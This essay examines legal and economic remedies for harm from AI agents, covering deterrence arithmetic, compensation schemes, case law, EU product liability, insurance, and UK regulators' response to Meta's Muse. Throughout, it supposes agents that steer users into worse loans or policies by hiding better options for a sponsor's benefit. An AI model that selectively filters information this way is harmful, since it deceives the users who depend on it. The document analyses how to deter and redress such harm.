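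The danger is greater when users rarely discover the harm. Suppose an agent steers one borrower in ten into a loan that costs £500 too much, an average loss of £50 per borrower. A compensation scheme repays everyone who complains, but only 2% of the steered borrowers find out. The scheme then returns an average of £1 per borrower, so anyone who stopped getting a second quote because of it is worse off.

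Who pays for a backstop largely determines whether it also improves the agent. A deployer that pays for its own failures has a reason to prevent them, but under an industry-wide levy, a careless deployer may pay little more than a careful one.

### Harm that money cannot repair

Compensation can restore a borrower's lost £500, but not the health of a patient whose agent left out the one treatment that would have worked. Damages can greatly help her family by paying for her care and replacing her income, but they are a poor measure of what she lost. If she dies, the fixed bereavement award in England is about £15,000. Only some relatives qualify for it, though dependants can also claim for lost support.

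Compensation may do an injured patient little good, which is a good reason to prevent medical failures instead of only paying for them afterwards. Medical-device regulators can demand evidence before software goes on sale. But whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on the purpose its maker declares, so a general-purpose agent may not be covered even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. The prospect of paying damages can also make a deployer more careful, even when the money would not help the patient much.

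### How large must the penalty be?

The economist Gary Becker set out the logic of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Suppose a deployer gains G each time it steers a user, and there is a probability p that someone catches it and makes it pay a penalty F. If the deployer cares only about profit, it will stop steering when

p × F > G, which rearranges to F > G/p.

F includes everything the deployer loses in a case that comes to light, such as refunds, fines and future customers. If steering earns $40 a time, the penalty must exceed these amounts:

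| Share of cases caught | Penalty needed per caught case |
|---|---|
| 2% | $2,000 |
| 5% | $800 |
| 20% | $200 |
| 50% | $80 |

At a 2% detection rate, a $200 penalty for each detected case would do little to deter a deployer from steering users. A deployer that steered 100,000 users would earn $4m and pay $400,000 in penalties. An audit would be equally ineffective if it found nothing to punish or if its findings carried no penalty.

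Ordinary compensation is usually too small to deter a deployer from steering users. Suppose each steered user lost $60 and the deployer gained $40. If the deployer only has to repay the victims who come forward, steering stays profitable until it has repaid two-thirds of all victims.

Enormous penalties can't fully replace audits, because a company can't pay more than it has. A small deployer might distribute its profits to its owners and close before the claims arrive. Larger penalties also make the regulator's mistakes more costly for honest deployers. If a regulator wrongly penalises one honest recommendation in a thousand, a $2,000 penalty costs an honest deployer an average of $2 per recommendation. More accurate audits would reduce this cost, because the regulator could catch more steering without accusing more honest firms. Repeating the same flawed test more often would not, because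 it would also produce more wrongful penalties. Daniel Nagin's review of research on crime, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), found that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment, though companies may respond differently.

An audit can also detect the selection rule itself, and the regulator can then act on behalf of every customer. If the deployer gained $4m from steering and had a 20% chance of failing the audit, its total bill for failing would have to exceed $20m to make steering unprofitable on average. Repaying all 100,000 customers would cost $6m, so the fine would need to be more than $14m.

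The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher, for breaking consumer law (Mondaq, *The CMA's New (Draft) Guidance On Unfair Terms*, 2026). It has been able to impose fines without going to court since April 2025 (Cochrane, *Consumer protection under the DMCCA*, 2026).

The CMA has used this power sparingly. By October 2026 it had opened 20 investigations, and in the previous six months it had imposed fines of over £11.8m and ordered redress of over £2.3m, according to *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026). Those cases cover businesses from airlines to car parks, so an average deployer probably faces little risk of investigation.

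### What each backstop covers

Most forms of redress apply when there is a false statement, an injury or an unapproved payment. When an agent selectively filters the information it shows a user, there may be none of these, because the user reads only true statements and willingly makes a worse choice.

| Backstop | What normally triggers it | Does it cover selective filtering? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The agent carries out a regulated activity | Yes, if the regulator examines how the agent selects |
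| Claim for misrepresentation | A false statement or a misleading half-truth | Rarely |
| Claim for negligence or breach of contract | A careless service that causes a loss | Yes, if the user can prove what a competent agent would have shown |
| EU product liability | A defective product that causes injury or damages property or data | Possibly for injury, but not for purely financial loss |
| Financial ombudsman | A complaint about an authorised firm | Yes, if the user knows enough to complain |
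| Compensation fund | An authorised firm can't pay what it owes | Only if the firm already owed the user money |
| Reversal of payments | A payment without the user's consent | No |
| Professional indemnity insurance | The deployer is legally liable | Sometimes, but seldom for deliberate steering |
| AI performance insurance | Measured performance falls below an agreed level | Only if the measure counts omissions |

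### When a chatbot gives the wrong answer

The best-known case on chatbot liability is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada then refused his claim because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, didn't allow passengers to claim the discount after travel.

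Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found that the airline had negligently misrepresented its policy, and awarded about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but few are likely to accept that a company isn't responsible for its own chatbot.

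Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's false statement. If the chatbot had quoted the ordinary fares correctly and never mentioned the bereavement fare, a misrepresentation claim would have been much harder to win. Courts sometimes treat a half-truth as false, though. In *Dimmock v Hallett* (1866), a seller described farms as let to tenants without mentioning that the tenants had given notice, and an English court released the buyer from the sale. By the same reasoning, an agent that leaves out the cheapest lender and then offers "the cheapest loans on the market" has misled the borrower. If it offers only "three loans you could consider", it probably hasn't misrepresented anything.

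A borrower could instead argue that the deployer promised to search competently and failed. She would have to prove that a competent agent would have found the better loan, that she would have taken it, and how much she lost. Few people would bring such a claim to recover £200.

It may also be unclear whom to sue. According to Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026), guidance the CMA issued in March makes a retailer responsible for its own AI agent even if another company built it. The guidance doesn't directly settle who is responsible when a shopper's own agent misreads her instructions.

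Companies can divide the cost of an agent's failure by contract. The Legal 500 suggests that a business using another company's agent should agree in advance who pays if the supplier adds a feature without approval. By contrast, Meta's planned commercial terms placed all responsibility for AI errors on its business customers, according to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* (2026). Society for Computers and Law's *CMA investigates Meta's commercial terms* reports that Meta paused the rollout in October after objections to other clauses.

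### What doctors must not leave out

Medical malpractice law deals with omissions more directly. Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was expecting a large baby, faced a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor didn't mention the risk, partly because she thought Montgomery would then ask for a caesarean. The baby did get stuck and now has severe disabilities. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it. Montgomery won £5.25m without having to show that the doctor had said anything false.

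The duty has a gap that matters for agents. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the same court held that a doctor may decide which alternatives are reasonable if a responsible body of medical opinion would agree. Doctors must therefore describe the reasonable options fairly, but they have considerable freedom to decide which options those are.

A doctor who relies on an agent's summary still owes her patient the same duties. If the agent left out an important clinical trial, she might argue that any competent doctor would have trusted the summary. If that argument succeeded, the patient would have to seek compensation from the company behind the agent. Courts have not settled what that company owes a patient who is not its customer.

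A patient must also show that the omission caused the harm. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's negligence delayed a man's cancer treatment and cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two, because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. An agent that regularly left out treatments with a 42% chance of success could therefore harm thousands of patients, none of whom could win in court. English courts are more willing to compensate people for losing a chance of financial gain.

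### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if nobody was negligent. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and if technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, they can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. That would help an injured patient who can't see how an agent chose its evidence.

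The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Under its preamble, purely financial loss does not trigger liability. An injured patient can recover lost earnings caused by the injury, but a borrower who loses only money, or a saver who chose the wrong pension, has no claim under the directive.

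Even claims for medical harm may be uncertain. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing bad advice was not a defective product. The revised directive still excludes information from its definition of a product. An agent is software, so the directive covers it, but its maker may argue that a misleading summary is only information.

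### Getting a payment back

UK banks must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next working day. This protects a user whose agent spends money without her consent, but not if she approved the wrong purchase because the agent hid a better one.

Meta's agent, Muse, asks for approval before every purchase, according to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026). Media Drum World points out that a customer who approves a wrong order may find it harder to argue that the mistake wasn't hers. So the approval step protects users against unwanted payments, but may weaken their claim to a refund for a wrong order.

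Section 75 of the UK's Consumer Credit Act also protects people who pay by credit card, by making the card company share the seller's liability for purchases between £100 and £30,000. The consumer group Which? warns that nobody yet knows whether this covers purchases made through an AI platform. Even if it does, the seller must have broken the contract or misrepresented the goods, so a buyer could not claim merely because an agent bought an overpriced kettle.

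Spending limits can at least cap the damage. In November 2026, an agent in a test supervised by the FCA bought nine small pizzas under a mandate that capped each payment and the monthly total. It never saw the customer's account details. Limits like these would stop an agent from emptying an account, but not from choosing the worse of two affordable products.

American bank customers may have less protection. Under federal rules on electronic transfers, a customer who gives someone her card or password is generally liable for transfers that person makes beyond her instructions, until she tells the bank that the person is no longer authorized. It is unsettled whether an AI agent would count as such a person.

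### Insurance for the deployer

UK financial advisers must have professional indemnity insurance, which pays clients when a firm is legally liable for bad professional work. It can cover selective filtering caused by carelessness, such as a badly tested ranking, but it usually excludes deliberate wrongdoing. Victims of intentional steering may therefore have to rely on whatever money the deployer has left.

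Some insurers have started to exclude AI altogether. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional cover. A small broker could discover only after a claim that its policy doesn't cover its AI agent.

Insurers worry that many customers could fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 brokers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a £1m claim. If the claims are independent, it can expect to pay around £10m a year and almost never more than £20m. If all the brokers use the same model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £1bn in the other. The average cost is the same, but few insurers could survive paying £1bn in one year.

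Specialist insurance policies have begun to cover AI failures. Since 2025, the Canadian company Armilla has offered cover through Lloyd's of London that pays out when an AI system performs worse than an agreed standard. An agent could meet an accuracy standard while hiding every cheap loan from its user. An insurer could instead set a limit on the share of test cases in which the agent favours a randomly chosen sponsor. The insurer would then have a financial reason to run those tests, and could charge less to cover agents that favour the sponsor less often.

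Insurance can also weaken deterrence, because the insurer bears part of the penalty. The FCA therefore forbids firms from insuring themselves against its fines.

### Inside and outside the UK's perimeter

The regulatory perimeter is the legal boundary between activities that need authorisation and those that do not. A firm inside the perimeter must meet the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires it to avoid causing foreseeable harm and give customers the information they need. Its customers can complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order a firm to pay more than £400,000. If the firm goes out of business, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme may pay customers what the firm owed them, usually up to £85,000 for bad investment advice.

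The ombudsman is better suited than a court to deal with selective filtering. It decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, so a customer doesn't have to identify a false statement, and it can ask the firm for its records. But it normally acts only on a complaint, which a customer has no reason to make if she never learns of the better product.

Britain's response to hidden commissions on car loans shows how compensation can reach people who never noticed a problem. Marcus Johnson bought a used car in 2017 with a loan arranged by the dealer. The dealer's documents suggested that it had searched a panel of lenders, but one lender had first refusal and paid the dealer a commission equal to 55% of Johnson's total credit charges. In August 2025 the Supreme Court held that the dealer owed him no duty of loyalty, but that his relationship with the lender was unfair. It awarded him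 the commission of about £1,650, with interest. Two months later the FCA proposed a compensation scheme for some 14 million similar agreements. It estimated that lenders would pay £8.2bn in compensation and about £11bn in total, including the cost of running the scheme. Under the proposal, lenders would contact affected customers instead of waiting for complaints.

A general-purpose agent may fall outside these protections. Mills warns that such tools could shape people's financial decisions without clear oversight, because British rules depend on which activities a company carries out. People who take financial advice from these tools generally have no right to go to the ombudsman or claim from the compensation scheme, and few realise it. His first recommendation is for the FCA to "secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter", though Parliament sets that perimeter.

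Only some of what agents do requires authorisation. Introducing a borrower to a lender normally does, because it counts as credit broking, but recommending a cash savings account normally doesn't. If an agent left the best account out of its advice to the savers who hold £300bn in low-interest accounts, they might therefore have no access to the ombudsman.

A company that carries out regulated activities without authorisation commits a crime, and its customers may be able to cancel the resulting deals. In *Adams v Options* (2021), an unauthorised introducer had persuaded a man to move his pension into an investment in storage units. The Court of Appeal let him cancel his contract with the pension company, even though that company was authorised. A borrower whose agent unlawfully arranged a loan might have a similar claim against the lender, even if the agent said nothing false. Lenders therefore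 have good reason to check which agents send them customers.

### What the regulators told the agents' makers

Four UK regulators issued a joint statement on 30 October 2026 describing how existing law applies to personal AI agents. The regulators are the CMA, the FCA, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom, which work together through the DRCF. On 16 November they wrote to ministers about their work and what they expect of firms (DRCF, 2026). The Legal 500 reports that the regulators want firms to contact them early, meet the legal requirements before launch and reassess their products after every significant change.

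The FCA published its expectations on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The Paypers reports that calling a company a technology provider doesn't exempt it from authorisation. Activities that may need authorisation include payment services, credit broking and financial advice. When a bank uses another company's agent, the bank and its senior managers remain responsible for following the rules. The FCA also asked firms to consider whether to accept payments that an AI agent instructs, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so.

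These documents should make it harder for a company to claim that it didn't know the rules. But a regulator's statement can't give users a right to compensation that Parliament hasn't created.

### Muse arrives in Britain

Meta launched Muse in the UK the same day the FCA published its expectations. The FCA's head of innovation, Colin Payne, said Meta had declined to test Muse in the regulator's sandbox beforehand, according to Media Drum World's summary of WIRED's reporting. He added that such tests take weeks or months to plan and that Meta had told the FCA about the launch only the month before. Meta said it had engaged constructively with regulators.

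The CMA had more success with Muse's terms and conditions. It announced that Meta had made them fairer after several weeks of discussions, but didn't list the changes (CMA, 2026). WIRED reported that Meta must now use "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse. Meta still warns in the terms that Muse may produce inaccurate output and may not complete actions as intended.

Bambridge (2026), writing for Politico in *Meta's UK rollout for its Muse AI agent*, compared the agent's British and American terms and found that British users have far more protection. According to El Balad's *بوليتيكو*, an Arabic report on the comparison, the American terms cap Meta's liability at $250, except for gross negligence, deliberate misconduct or fraud, while the British terms have no cap. British consumer law requires services to be provided with reasonable skill and care, but no court has yet applied that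 standard to an AI agent.

Renewing car insurance is one of the tasks Meta suggests for Muse. Suppose it renews a woman's policy for £480 without mentioning an equivalent one at £410. She would have to show that an agent built with reasonable skill and care would have found the cheaper policy. Muse's record of its actions might help her, but it wouldn't necessarily list the insurers Muse never considered. The standard also concerns competence more than loyalty, so it may not protect her from an agent that skilfully steers her towards a worse deal.

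The CMA may be better placed to act for her than she is to act for herself. It expects suppliers not to mislead people or leave out key information about their agents. But the right to redress for unfair commercial practices that Parliament gave consumers in 2014 covered only misleading actions and aggressive selling, not misleading omissions. The CMA can pursue omissions itself, and it has promised to keep reviewing how Muse works in practice.

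Meta has also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the ICO, according to the regulator's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). The scheme will give the ICO information about how Muse uses personal data and what users think of it. This could reveal problems early, but the scheme offers no compensation to users.

### How America and the EU differ

EU consumers may have a better claim over omissions than British consumers. Since 2022, EU law has required member states to give remedies, including compensation, to consumers harmed by unfair commercial practices such as misleading omissions. A French borrower whose agent concealed a paid ranking might therefore sue where a British borrower would have to rely on the CMA. EU law also lets approved consumer groups sue on behalf of many people, which makes small losses worth pursuing.

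Proving such a claim will still be difficult. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove, but in February 2025 it announced plans to withdraw the proposal. Claims for purely financial loss therefore depend mostly on each country's own law. The EU's AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but doesn't give users a right to compensation. The UK has no equivalent Act and relies on existing regulators. According to the law firm Ashurst's summary of a DRCF paper, this growing difference will significantly affect how companies that operate in both places comply.

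American law has no general duty of loyalty for consumer agents. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) notes that developers and deployers don't have to disclose their conflicts of interest, so consumers may suffer harm they can't see. It proposes a duty of loyalty, particularly for agents used in finance and health care. The draft AI AGENT Act, which has not become law, would require an agent with access to someone's email and credit cards to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", according to a summary from Senator Warner's office (2026).

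American courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation, which fits the deterrence condition unusually well. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that courts should use these awards to make up for wrongdoers who escape liability. If one victim in 50 wins a case, each award should be 50 times the loss, so a user who lost $60 would receive $3,000. Class actions could achieve something similar by bringing all 50 victims into one case. But many American consumer contracts require customers to use private arbitration and give up class actions. The Supreme Court upheld such a clause in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), in a dispute over about $30.
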